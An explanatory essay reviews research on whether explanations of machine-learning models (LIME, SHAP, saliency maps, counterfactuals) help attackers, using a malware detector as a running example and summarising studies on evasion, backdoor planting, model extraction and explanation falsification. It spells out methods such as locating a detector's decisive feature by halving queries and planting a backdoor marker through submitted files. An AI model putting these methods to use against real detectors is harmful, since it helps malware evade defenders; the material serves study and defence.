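# Do explanations of AI systems help attackers, and can users' low ratings of explanations reveal a model's weaknesses?

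## What counts as an explanation, and what counts as an attack?

Explainable AI is a branch of machine learning research that tries to give people reasons for what a model does. Many of the best-performing models are too complex for even their developers to follow directly, so researchers have built methods that attach a reason to an individual output. Companies use these methods to debug models, satisfy regulators and explain automated rejections to the people affected. Adversarial machine learning studies how people fool, corrupt and copy models. The two fields overlap because attackers can read explanations too. Explanations might also help defenders, if the people who read them notice that something is wrong and complain. How much explanations help either side depends a good deal on the kind of explanation and the kind of attack.

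### Four explanations of one verdict

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation as the information that passes from the model to the user. Taken literally, that includes the output alone, so a slightly narrower definition is more useful: an explanation is anything a system shows a person as the reason for a model's output.

A Windows malware detector scans files and flags some as malicious. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026) describes the usual design. The detector measures properties of each file without running it, such as how random its bytes look, which text strings it contains and which outside functions it imports. A model then turns these measurements, called features, into a score. An analyst deciding what to do about an alert needs to know whether it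 reflects malicious behaviour or a quirk of the model's training data.

Suppose the program scores a file at 0.90, where 1 means certainly malicious. The analyst might see any of the following (the details are hypothetical):

- A feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output: random-looking bytes +0.50, an imported function for writing into another program's memory +0.30.
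- A counterfactual explanation, which is a nearby input that would have received a different decision. Here it might be an otherwise identical file with less random-looking bytes, which the program would have let through.
- A written explanation, in which a few sentences of ordinary prose connect the file's compressed contents and its imports to a known style of attack. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Explainable Malware Analysis* (2026) describes language models doing this job, turning registry edits and network activity into text that analysts can use.
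- A reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer. This one is available only if a language model is making the decision. A written explanation, by contrast, can come from a separate system after the decision.

### Where the scores come from

Three feature attribution methods appear often in the security literature. They differ in how much access to the model they need, which matters to attackers.

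*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method for explaining a model's prediction on a single input. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of its parts switched off, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a simple formula to the resulting scores, typically a weighted sum of a few features, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights in that formula are the explanation, and they hold only for inputs close to the original. LIME does not need access to the model's internals. Using 5,000 altered copies, it could explain a prediction by a model made of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop.

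*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Suppose the malware detector's average score across all files is 0.10. Knowing only that the bytes look random raises the expected score to 0.50, knowing only about the suspicious import raises it to 0.30, and knowing both raises it to 0.90. If the bytes come first, they add 0.40 and the import adds 0.40. If the import comes first, it adds 0.20 and the bytes add 0.60. SHAP averages over the possible orders, so the bytes get 0.50 and the import gets 0.30. With the starting 0.10, these add up exactly to the model's output, a property the paper calls local accuracy. The number of combinations grows rapidly with the number of features, so practical versions of SHAP estimate the averages from samples or take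 advantage of the structure of particular models.

Gradient saliency comes from image recognition. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed the derivative of a class score, such as the score for "dog", with respect to every pixel. The result is a map of the image that is brightest where a small change would most change the prediction, as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes it. The method is very fast because one backward pass through the network produces the whole map, but it requires access to the network's internals. An outsider who can run LIME on somebody else's model through its ordinary interface still cannot get an exact saliency map unless the operator supplies it.

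### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of explanations that people often confuse. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the model's output depended on, and plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the gap with an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement measures plausibility and should play no part in testing faithfulness, since a person who could check an explanation against the model's real workings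 would not need the explanation. A user's thumbs-down is therefore evidence mainly about plausibility, and only indirectly about the model.

A sound mathematical basis does not guarantee that an explanation shows what the detector used, either. Mohseni and colleagues proved that SHAP, in the version that respects correlations between features, gives credit to features the model never uses. If ten features carry the same information and the detector uses only one, each receives a tenth of the credit, so 90% goes to features the detector ignores. They confirmed this by adding redundant features to a standard malware dataset without changing the detectors. Another version of SHAP fills in missing features with values from unrelated files, so it tests the detector on combinations that no real program would have. Both versions calculate their scores correctly, but an analyst or attacker who reads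 the scores as a list of the features the detector used can be badly wrong.

With text the problem is probably worse. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that language models' explanations of themselves lean towards plausibility, and conjectures that training on human feedback may be part of the cause. For reasoning traces, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) treats faithfulness as whether the written steps capture the model's internal decision-making. Nobody can observe that process directly in full, so researchers rely on proxies. For explanations that score input features, one proxy is to delete the highest-ranked parts of the input and see whether the decision changes. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), different proxies rest on different assumptions, and conclusions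 about faithfulness can vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which seems right because any explanation simpler than the model must leave something out.

A "good explanation" can therefore be one that is faithful, plausible, short, or stable under small changes to the input. Subhash and colleagues point out that the right mix of these properties depends on the use. A rejected loan applicant needs a brief list in which every item would really change the outcome, while a scientist looking for new protein interactions may be willing to sift through false leads. The claim that good explanations expose a model's weaknesses applies mainly to faithful ones. A user who rates an explanation highly is mostly responding to its plausibility.

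### The main attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the latest edition of the standard catalogue of attacks maintained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Some of these attacks make a model give wrong answers, and others extract information from it.

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input so that a deployed model gets it wrong. The security firm Skylight Cyber did this to a commercial malware detector made by Cylance. According to CERT/CC, an organisation that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, the attacker only had to append certain strings to a malicious file. The attack reportedly worked on about 85% of the malicious files tested, though Cylance measured 50% in its own tests. Evasion is much like searching for a counterfactual explanation, since both involve looking for a nearby input that gets a different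 decision. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, distinguish the two by purpose, since a counterfactual explanation is meant to interpret the model and an evasion attack is meant to deceive it.

A poisoning attack happens earlier, during training. Vassilev and colleagues describe a 2008 demonstration in which researchers added emails labelled as spam, but full of words from legitimate mail, to a spam filter's training data. The filter then started blocking legitimate messages.

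A backdoor is a hidden rule, planted during training, that makes the model misbehave when a chosen trigger appears. It uses the same access as spoiling a filter for everyone but is harder to notice. In the first demonstration, from 2017, the trigger was a small patch on an image. The researchers added the patch to some training images and relabelled them, and the model learned to put any image with the patch into the class they had chosen. Malware detectors are exposed to a version of this attack because their makers often train them on files that outsiders submit. An attacker could submit harmless files that all carry the same odd marker, let the usual antivirus tools label them harmless, and later put the marker in a malicious file.

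Model extraction means building a copy of a model from its answers to queries. In *A View on Vulnerabilites*, Pachl, Langer and colleagues give the example of a rival who sends many applications to a lender's credit-scoring model and trains a substitute on the replies. Membership inference means working out whether a given record was in the training data. Their example is a hospital's model for diagnosing a rare disease, where learning that someone's record was in the training data may by itself reveal a private medical fact. A related attack, model inversion, tries to reconstruct all or part of a private record.

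### What the attacker can see

Security researchers usually sort attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture, parameters and training data. A black-box attacker can send inputs and read outputs but knows little or nothing else. A grey-box attacker falls in between, and might know what features a malware detector measures but not how it weighs them.

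An interface that returns explanations fits neither end of this scale. In *SoK*, a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) object that researchers use the label "black-box" both for services that return only a verdict and for services that return a full gradient. A gradient can reveal far more about the model. If a model's score is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, the gradient of that score is the list of weights. A single gradient explanation therefore reveals every weight, and the attacker can then work out the constant from the model's ordinary output. The attacker now has all the parameters, even though the operator never published them. Few deployed models are that simple, and a counterfactual or a short list of important features reveals much less. Oksuz and colleagues therefore consider what the attacker knows about the model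 separately from what the interface returns.

An attacker can also compute explanations without the operator's help, either from the model's ordinary outputs, as LIME allows, or from a copy of the model. Switching off the official explanations does not stop these attacker-derived explanations, so any estimate of the damage the official ones do needs a comparison with what the attacker could have worked out anyway.

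### Who reads the explanation

In the malware case, at least five kinds of people might see an explanation. One is the person affected by the detector's decisions, such as a small software developer whose harmless installer keeps getting flagged. Another is the paying user, the company that bought the detector. The others are an in-house analyst who investigates the alerts, an auditor who checks whether the detector works as its maker claims, and an attacker who wants to get a malicious file past it.

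One person can hold two of these roles. A malware author can buy a licence, scan their own files and read the explanations. If the product collects ratings, the operator will receive the malware author's ratings too. Oksuz and colleagues recommend that any description of an attack name the person who sends the query, the person whose data the explanation concerns and the adversary. These are often the same person. In other attacks, the adversary obtains an explanation prepared for someone else, perhaps because that person shared it or because it leaked, and uses it to reconstruct that person's private data.

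### Using explanations and falsifying them

Pachl and colleagues separate attacks that use explanations from attacks on the explanations themselves. In the first kind, the attacker reads an explanation to help fool the model, copy it or extract private data, and generally benefits when the explanation is faithful. In the second, the attacker falsifies an explanation so that someone else will believe it.

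In the basic form of falsification, the attacker makes a small change to an input so that the model's prediction stays about the same but the explanation changes. Pachl and colleagues imagine a tampered CT scan on which the diagnosis is still correct but the highlighted region has moved, so a radiologist takes a biopsy from the wrong place. An accuracy check would miss this because the diagnosis hasn't changed. Most published attacks of this kind assume that the attacker knows the model's internals, but *eXIAA* (2025) describes one on image classifiers that doesn't require this knowledge. That attack fits both categories because it uses a genuine explanation to produce a misleading one. The attacker takes the explanation of an image from the model's runner-up class and uses it to alter the target image.

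## Why would a good explanation help an attacker?

Suppose a malware author submits a file, the detector flags it, and the product shows which features caused the alert. The author now has a list of things to change. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, call this a paradox: operators provide explanations to justify a model's predictions, and an adversary who learns which features matter most can design better attacks. The argument has four premises:

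1. A faithful explanation shows what the decision depended on.
2. To get a different decision, an attacker must change something the decision depended on.
3. The attacker can make that change and still get what they wanted.
4. The attacker did not already know what to change, and could not have found out as cheaply.

If all four hold, the explanation makes the attack easier. Most of the disagreement is about what attackers can change and what they could have learned anyway.

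### A detector with three features

Imagine a detector that checks each file for random-looking bytes (a), an imported function for writing into another program's memory (b) and a suspicious text string (c). Each letter equals 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. The detector computes

score = −2 + 3a + b + 0.5c

and flags any file that scores above zero. A file with all three features scores 2.5. Without the random-looking bytes it scores −0.5, and the detector lets it through. Removing the import leaves a score of 1.5, removing the string leaves 2, and removing both leaves 1, so none of those changes helps.

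A faithful feature attribution would credit 3 points to the bytes, 1 to the import and 0.5 to the string. An attacker who also sees the score can plan the attack without trial and error, because the file is 2.5 points over the threshold and only the bytes contribute more than that.

With three features, guessing would have worked nearly as well as an explanation. But suppose the detector uses 100 features, a single one of which decides the verdict, and returns only "malicious" or "harmless". The attacker wants to remove as few features as possible, because each removal might break the malware. A faithful explanation lets the attacker find the deciding feature in one try, instead of the roughly 50 it takes on average when removing one feature at a time.

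But that comparison overstates how much the explanation helps, because testing features one at a time is inefficient. The attacker could instead remove half the features from a test copy, which doesn't need to work as malware, and see whether the verdict changes. This shows which half contains the decisive feature, and repeated halving finds it in at most seven queries.

An attacker can learn more from numerical scores. If the score is a weighted sum, the attacker can query the full file once and then query it again with each feature removed. The drop in the score each time is that feature's weight, and subtracting the weights from the full score gives the constant. After 101 queries the attacker knows the whole formula. An explanation would have saved much of that effort, but the detector would have been weak without it, because a single removable feature outweighs everything else. How much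 the saved effort helps the attacker depends on whether the operator charges for queries, limits them or watches for long runs of nearly identical files.

### What the attacker can change

An explanation of a decision helps an attacker mainly when it reveals something the attacker can change. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) gives the example of a woman whose loan application a bank's model has rejected. The model would have accepted her if she earned €5,000 a year more and had one fewer outstanding loan. It would also have accepted her if she had claimed to own two more pets than she does. She probably doesn't have to prove how many pets she has, so an explanation that mentions pets shows her how to fool the model. An explanation that mentions salary is mostly honest advice, because a bank can check her salary and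 a higher one makes her a safer borrower.

The same distinction applies to malware. If a piece of malware works by writing into another program's memory, removing the import it needs to do this stops it working, and the detector is then right to let the file through. Random-looking bytes may be easier to disguise without affecting what the program does. In the Cylance case, appending strings to the file was enough to get it past the detector.

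An attacker may also know what change to an input would fool a model but struggle to make that change in practice. Freiesleben describes an attacker who wants to fool a postal service's digit reader. An attack that works on the pixel values may fail when printed on an envelope, because the ink, background and camera angle all affect the image the model receives. Similarly, an explanation of a malware verdict shows which measurement to change, but the attacker still has to build a working program with the new measurement.

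### Counterfactual explanations as attacks

A counterfactual explanation comes closest to handing over a finished attack. An adversarial example is the altered input that an evasion attacker produces, and researchers usually find both by solving the same problem. Given an input x and a model f, they look for a new input x′ that minimises

distance(x, x′) + λ × distance(f(x′), desired decision)

Minimizing the first term keeps the new input close to the original, and minimizing the second produces the decision that the applicant or attacker wants. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

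In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) compared a standard method for generating counterfactuals with two well-known attacks, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack. They worked out that, under suitable settings, all three return the same point when the model's score is a weighted sum, at least near the input in question.

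An explanation can reveal the same changes to an input that an attack would make. If the three-feature detector's features can take any value instead of just 0 and 1, the shortest route to a score of zero changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so the DeepFool attack lowers a by 0.73, b by 0.24 and c by 0.12. A counterfactual explanation method that looks for the nearest input with a score of zero finds the same changes.

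Pawelczyk and colleagues also tested the methods on real income, bail and credit data. For income and bail, they ranked the features by how much each method changed them, then measured how closely the rankings from counterfactual methods and attacks matched. Methods of the same general type had average correlations between 0.90 and 1.00, where 1 means identical rankings, while some pairs of different types were as low as 0.63. To make the comparison fair, the researchers let the counterfactual methods alter every feature, including ones a rejected applicant can't change, such as age. Explanations limited to changes an applicant can make would probably resemble attacks less. The researchers end by asking whether decision makers who issue counterfactual explanations are tricking their own models.

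If explanations and attacks use the same calculation, the difference between them is not obvious. Wachter and colleagues, who brought counterfactual explanations into machine learning in 2017, called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". But they noted that attacks tend to spread tiny changes over many variables, while a useful explanation changes only a few, and that attacks often produce images that could not occur in reality. *Generative Example-Based Explanations* (2024) similarly requires counterfactuals to be realistic examples with changes that a person can see and interpret.

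Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both of the differences Wachter and colleagues propose. Other researchers had fooled image classifiers by changing a single pixel, and no explanation could make fewer changes. Others had fooled a classifier with photographs of printed adversarial images, taken with cheap cameras, so these images can occur in reality. Browne and Swift think the difference lies in whether the inputs mean something to people, as an applicant's income does and the brightness of one pixel does not.

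Freiesleben disagrees, using the example of an image classifier that is always right. Its counterfactual for a handwritten 3 might be a similar image that it reads as a 9, and that image really would be a 9. This classifier has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, so the two can't be the same thing. On this account, an adversarial example must be misclassified, but a counterfactual need not be. Freiesleben adds a smaller difference, which is that a counterfactual has to be the closest input that gets another decision, whereas an attack only has to be close enough. *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) formalizes misclassification with a second function that assigns the true label, standing in for a human expert.

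Freiesleben's criterion seems the most useful for security, because an attacker needs the model to be wrong and does not care whether people find the change meaningful. A file that still does its damage is malicious whatever its bytes look like, so any counterfactual that preserves the damage is an attack. The standard calculation uses only the model's decisions, so an operator who generates counterfactuals automatically cannot tell from the calculation alone which are legitimate advice and which are working attacks.

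### The duality between explanations and attacks

Counterfactuals are a special case because they already consist of changed inputs. In *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) proved a link between adversarial examples and explanations that list reasons. They define an explanation as a minimal set of feature values that guarantees a verdict whatever the other features are, and a counterexample as a minimal set that guarantees some other verdict. A set is minimal if dropping any value would lose the guarantee.

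They proved that every explanation contradicts every counterexample on at least one feature. Otherwise, some file could match both, and the model would have to give that file two different verdicts.

For example, lowering the constant in the three-feature detector from −2 to −3.2 makes the detector more lenient. Random-looking bytes are no longer enough to get a file flagged; the file must also have at least one of the other two features.

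| Guarantees "malicious" (explanations) | Guarantees "harmless" (counterexamples) |
|---|---|
| a and b both present | a absent |
| a and c both present | b and c both absent |

Each entry on the left contradicts each entry on the right. Anyone with the complete left column can work out the right one by finding the minimal sets of changes that contradict every explanation. To attack a particular file, Ignatiev and colleagues change it to match the closest counterexample and leave its other features unchanged. For a file with all three features, that means removing the random-looking bytes.

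However, the attacker needs the complete column, and a deployed system would normally show only one explanation. An attacker who sees just "a and b both present" knows that a successful change must remove a or b. If they remove b, the file still scores 0.3 and the detector still flags it.

How much one explanation helps an attacker varies enormously. In an example from *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023), the verdict has a single explanation made up of three features, and changing any one of them can flip it. Reading that explanation gives an attacker three features to try. In an experiment by Ignatiev and colleagues, one explanation would have helped much less. They trained a neural network to tell handwritten fives from sixes and allowed only a patch of 20 pixels to vary in one image of a five. They found 20 explanations, each a single black pixel that guaranteed "five" by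 itself. To get "six", an attacker had to turn all 20 pixels white. Any one explanation would identify only one of those pixels, though it would look like all the attacker needed to change. A decision with a short, simple explanation can therefore be hard to overturn if the model had many other sufficient reasons for it.

These explanations are also hard to compute. Key steps are NP-hard, meaning no known method solves them efficiently in every case, and the number of explanations can grow exponentially. The method also needs a way to answer logical questions about the whole model, which an outside attacker would not normally have. LIME and SHAP offer no comparable guarantees.

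Later research brought the result closer to the explanations an operator might show a user. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) applies it to explanations of a single input. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) adds a distance limit, so an explanation becomes a minimal set of features that, if left unchanged, rules out any adversarial example within that distance. According to *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024), if changing a set of features within the limit flips the decision, an adversarial example exists. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) states most clearly the property that matters to an attacker, which is that every explanation includes at least one feature from every set of features whose change would flip the decision.

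For explanations of this kind, then, it is a theorem that an attacker must change something the explanation lists in order to change the model's prediction. But Ignatiev and colleagues count any nearby input with a different prediction as an adversarial example, even if the new prediction is correct, so the attacker still has to find a change that fools the model and keeps the malware working.

### Measuring what the explanation adds

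An attack that uses explanations and succeeds does not show that the explanations were to blame. Oksuz and colleagues propose comparing it with the same attack without them. In slightly simplified notation, the added gain from explanations is

added gain = M(o, e, K, Q) − M(o, K, Q)

Here M measures the attack's success, o is the model's ordinary output, e is the explanation, K is what the attacker already knows, and Q is the number of queries allowed. If M measures error, so that lower is better for the attacker, the sign is reversed.

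In the earlier example of a detector with 100 features, suppose an attack succeeds if the attacker gets a file past the detector with only one feature removed. With a single attempt, an attacker with an explanation always succeeds and one without succeeds 1% of the time, so the added gain is 99 percentage points. With eight attempts, the attacker without an explanation can use seven to find the right feature by halving and one to submit the real file, so the added gain is zero. It is also zero, for any number of attempts, if the attacker has stolen the detector's formula. The detector and the explanation are the same in all these cases, so how dangerous an explanation is depends on who reads it and how many queries they can make.

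Comparisons of attacks with and without explanations are easy to get wrong. Oksuz and colleagues found that many studies also change the optimiser, the query strategy or the design of the copied model when they add explanations, so it is impossible to tell which change caused an improvement. A weak baseline can also make explanations look more useful than they are. If the attacker without explanations removed features one at a time, eight attempts would succeed 8% of the time, and explanations would appear to add 92 percentage points even though they would add nothing to a better search.

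Counting queries is also tricky because, as Oksuz and colleagues point out, a single request for a LIME or SHAP explanation can make the operator's servers run the model many times. If LIME uses 5,000 altered copies of an input, the attacker sends one query and gets a summary of 5,000 results. An attacker able to send those 5,000 queries directly could compute much the same explanation without the operator's help, so part of the explanation's benefit is that the attacker needs fewer queries.

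### Explanations that mislead the attacker

One reply to the argument is that real explanations are often too unfaithful to help an attacker. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) cites evidence that LIME's ranking of features depends heavily on random noise and on how many altered copies of the input it uses. Some versions of SHAP can also give credit to features that the model ignores. An attacker who trusts such explanations will waste effort on the wrong features.

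The reply has some merit, but attackers can check explanations in a way that ordinary users usually can't. If an explanation wrongly attributes the detection to the import, the attacker can remove the import and see that the detector still flags the file, which uses only one query. A rejected loan applicant who acts on a wrong explanation might spend a year paying off the wrong debt. Bad explanations therefore offer little protection against attackers unless queries are scarce, and they probably hurt honest readers more than attackers.

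A more principled version of the reply is that any single explanation may reveal little about the model. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) compares the set of all models that agree with a given prediction with the set of those that would also produce the same explanation. It calls the explanation informative if the second set is less complex, using a standard measure of how well the functions in a set can fit random noise. Gradient and counterfactual explanations fail this test if the reader knows only that the model's score varies smoothly enough to have a gradient. SHAP fails it for decision trees of unlimited depth. These explanations become informative if the reader also knows that the model is simple or stable, for instance that the tree is shallow.

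The three-feature detector is thus close to a best case for the attacker, since LIME and SHAP recover the weights of a linear model. For a large neural network, one explanation may reveal very little about the model's overall behavior. But an attacker trying to get one file past a detector doesn't need to understand its overall behavior, because even a counterfactual that reveals little about it still identifies an input that passes. The result is therefore probably more reassuring about copying a model than about evading it.

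### Clear explanations of robust models

Readable explanations can also be a sign that a model is hard to attack. Vadillo and colleagues review several studies in which models trained to resist attack were easier to interpret. The usual way to build such a model is adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly finds the small changes to the training examples that most confuse the model, then trains it on the changed examples. In image recognition, saliency maps of ordinary models often look like noise, while those of robust models often pick out recognisable parts of the object. According to one study that Vadillo and colleagues cite, the farther an image is from the boundary between two classes, the more closely its saliency map resembles the image.

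Günther and colleagues' theory fits this pattern. They show that gradient explanations are informative for models whose gradients are small and change slowly. Small gradients also make a model harder to fool, because a small change to the input can change the score only slightly. For a linear model, the shortest distance to the decision boundary is the score divided by the length of the weight vector, which comes to 0.78 for the flagged file in the original three-feature example. Halving the weights while keeping the file's score the same would double this distance, but the explanations would be just as exact.

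So a clear saliency map is no evidence that a model is weak, and for images it may be mild evidence that the model is robust. This does not refute the argument, because it compares different models, while the added gain compares attacks on a single model with and without its explanations. A robust model could be harder to attack than a fragile one and still become somewhat easier to attack once its operator publishes clear maps.

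The pattern may not extend far beyond images either. Cresswell notes that in other kinds of data, the features that adversarial training favours often don't match patterns people can perceive, and the training can make explanations less faithful. A malware detector that works from file measurements may get little of this benefit.

### Defenders learn the same facts

An operator can learn anything from an explanation that an attacker can, and usually earlier. Freiesleben suggests that the postal service could use counterfactuals to see which pen strokes its digit reader relies on, and improve the reader where those strokes look wrong. In the three-feature example, an analyst would notice from the explanation that one feature's weight is greater than the file's margin of 2.5. Changing all three weights to 1.5 would keep the file's score at 2.5, but removing any single feature would now leave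 it at 1, still over the threshold. The attacker would have to remove two features, one of which the malware might need. A real developer would also have to check that the new weights didn't flag too many harmless files.

This is a good reason to compute explanations but a weaker reason to show them to outsiders, because the operator has the model and can generate as many explanations as it likes in private. Publishing them helps the defence only if customers, auditors or independent researchers report faults that the operator missed and get them fixed before an attacker exploits them.

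## Do explanations make it easier to fool or corrupt a model?

Explanations sometimes make a model easier to fool or corrupt, though the evidence is weaker than the number of published attacks suggests. Researchers have used explanations to fool malware detectors, image classifiers and network monitors, and to plant backdoors. Few of them ran the same attack without explanations, so their success rates don't show how much the explanations helped. In most of these experiments, the attacker computed the explanations instead of reading ones that the operator supplied. Many researchers changed only the numbers a model receives, without checking that a real program or network traffic could produce them.

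### Malware detectors, with and without LIME

In *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, Amich and Eshete (2021) ran the same automated attack with and without explanations against seven malware detectors and a neural network that classifies handwritten digits. Five of the detectors use 1,549 yes-or-no features that record what a program did in a sealed test environment, such as which system functions it called. The other two use 2,351 measurements of the file itself. The attacker knows which features a model uses and can query it, but knows nothing else about it.

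The plain attack keeps changing features of a malicious file until the detector classifies it as harmless. When the features are yes-or-no, it can only add them, because removing one might break the malware. The guided attack first runs LIME on the file (or SHAP, for the digits) to find the features that push the model towards the correct answer, then changes only those. Adding a feature can help because its absence can count against a file. For example, if most harmless programs load a certain library, a program that doesn't load it may look more suspicious.

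| Model | Accuracy before attack | After plain attack | After guided attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program behaviour: neural network | 96% | 6.1% | 0% |
| Program behaviour: logistic regression | 95% | 21.8% | 0% |
| Program behaviour: random forest | 96% | 18.6% | 0% |
| Program behaviour: decision tree | 96% | 7.8% | 1.4% |
| Program behaviour: extra trees | 96% | 16.3% | 0% |
| File measurements: LightGBM | 97.3% | 56.1% | 27.2% |
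| File measurements: neural network | 93% | 12.1% | 11.7% |
| Handwritten digits: neural network | 99.4% | 33.1% | 24.7% |

Guidance lowered accuracy under attack by a further 13.4 percentage points on average. This additional drop ranged from 0.4 points for one neural network to 28.9 for LightGBM, a detector that combines many decision trees. For every model, it was smaller than the drop caused by the unguided attack.

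Amich and Eshete also explained the altered inputs and counted how many of the changes still pushed towards the correct answer. On average, 36% did in the plain attack and about 16% in the guided attack. The guided attack fooled the random forest, another combination of decision trees, every time, even though 51% of the changes still pushed towards the correct answer. They attributed the remaining errors in the guided attack to the limited accuracy and stability of LIME and SHAP. But they also used LIME and SHAP to count these errors, so the count itself may be partly wrong.

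The 13.4 points probably overstate how much an operator would help attackers by publishing explanations. LIME makes many extra queries, which the plain attacker didn't get and could have used to test features directly. The attacker who used LIME also ran it without the operator's help, so the experiment mostly measures the value of choosing features well, whoever computes the scores. Amich and Eshete changed only lists of features and did not address whether anyone could build a working program to match.

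### People editing hotel reviews

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people fool a model. They trained a linear model, which gives each word a weight, and BERT, an older language model from Google, to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Both models were right nearly 90% of the time, while people were right about 60% of the time, so participants had few useful intuitions about which reviews were fake.

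The 173 participants, recruited online, guessed the model's verdict on each review, then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the model's confidence. They could paraphrase or cut irrelevant details but couldn't change the reviewer's opinion of the hotel, and the researchers threw out submissions that did. Everyone could watch the model's verdict and confidence change as they edited.

Some groups also saw highlighted words. For the linear model, the highlights showed the word weights. For BERT, they came from LIME or from integrated gradients, a method that adds up the model's gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Two more groups got help from a "student", a linear model that the researchers trained to imitate BERT's verdicts on 13,700 other reviews. One of these groups saw the student's weights as highlights, and the other also saw lists of the 20 strongest words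 for each verdict. The groups had this help on 20 practice reviews but not on 10 test reviews.

| Model | Help | Average fall in confidence with help visible | With help hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 8.0 points | 5.9 points |
| Linear | Word weights | 21.3 | 8.9 |
| BERT | None | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| BERT | LIME | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 16.5 | 10.4 |
| BERT | Student's weights | 22.6 | 14.9 |
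| BERT | Student's weights and word lists | 29.9 | 23.6 |

Participants who could see the linear model's weights flipped 37% of its verdicts, compared with 8% in the group without help. On the test reviews, where they could no longer see the weights, their advantage shrank to 3 points of confidence, a difference of borderline statistical significance, and they flipped hardly any more verdicts than the others.

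LIME didn't help participants fool BERT, either while its highlights were visible or afterwards. The participants did pay attention to the highlights, since two-thirds of the first words they replaced came from the most strongly highlighted fifth of the review. Integrated gradients raised the share of flipped verdicts from 15% to 24% while its highlights were visible, but didn't help afterwards.

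Arora and colleagues conclude from the test reviews, where the highlights were hidden, that popular explanations of BERT don't help people manipulate it. Hiding the highlights is a good way to test whether people have learned something about the model. But an attacker has no reason to stop using the explanation, so the practice reviews, where the highlights were visible, are better evidence about security. On those reviews, integrated gradients did help people manipulate BERT.

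The student model helped most. With its weights and word lists, participants flipped 41% of BERT's verdicts during practice and 32% in the test, compared with 15% and 12% without help. Attackers can get this help even if the operator publishes nothing, since anyone who can collect enough of BERT's verdicts can train a student model.

None of the explanations, not even the exact weights of the linear model, made people significantly better at predicting the models' verdicts. Participants could learn that certain words pushed a verdict one way without being able to predict the verdict on a whole review, and knowing those words is enough for an attacker who only wants to change one decision.

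### Attacks on image and text models

EG-Booster, a 2022 follow-up to the malware experiments by the same two researchers, starts with an altered image from an existing attack. It uses feature attributions to add changes that are likely to matter and remove those that aren't, querying the classifier along the way. *XSUB* (Vu, Lai and Nguyen, 2024) describes it as highly effective when the attacker has full access to the model, but puts its success rate at 28.87% when the attacker can only send queries. *XSUB* promotes a competing attack, so its assessment is not neutral.

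The XSub attack assumes that the system returns a SHAP explanation with each prediction. The attacker finds the pixel that most supports the correct answer and replaces it using the most influential pixel from an image of another class. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, simply swapping one pixel fooled the classifier on 10.3% of the images it had classified correctly. Exaggerating the change up to a hundredfold raised this to 79.6%. Swapping 90 pixels with only mild exaggeration fooled it on 96%, but people could see the changes.

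XSub is one of the few attacks that depend on the operator's explanations. It uses a version of SHAP that needs access to the network's internals, so an outsider who can only send images couldn't run that version. But Vu and colleagues didn't test an equally extreme change to a random pixel, which might also have worked, given the earlier one-pixel attacks that Browne and Swift mention. If the hundredfold exaggeration is meant literally, it also pushes the pixel far outside the brightness range an ordinary image file can store, so the high success rate may not carry over to real pictures.

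*Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values* (Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein, 2026) compares a SHAP attack with a standard one, the fast gradient sign method, giving both full access to the model. The standard attack shifts every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the model's error, and the version used in the paper does this in several small steps. The SHAP attack changes only the pixels with large SHAP values, and changes the most influential ones most. It is meant to weaken the evidence for the correct class and strengthen the evidence against it, because weakening alone can leave a recognisable gap where the evidence used to be.

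The SHAP attack fooled the model more often than the gradient attack on animal faces (73% against 52%), human faces (98% against 69%) and handwritten digits (60% against 34%). The gradient attack did better on photographs of cats and dogs (98% against 89%), where the model was by far the largest of the four, with 66 million parameters. Mollard and colleagues think the gradient attack is less consistent because some models' gradients are too small or erratic to show which way to move a pixel.

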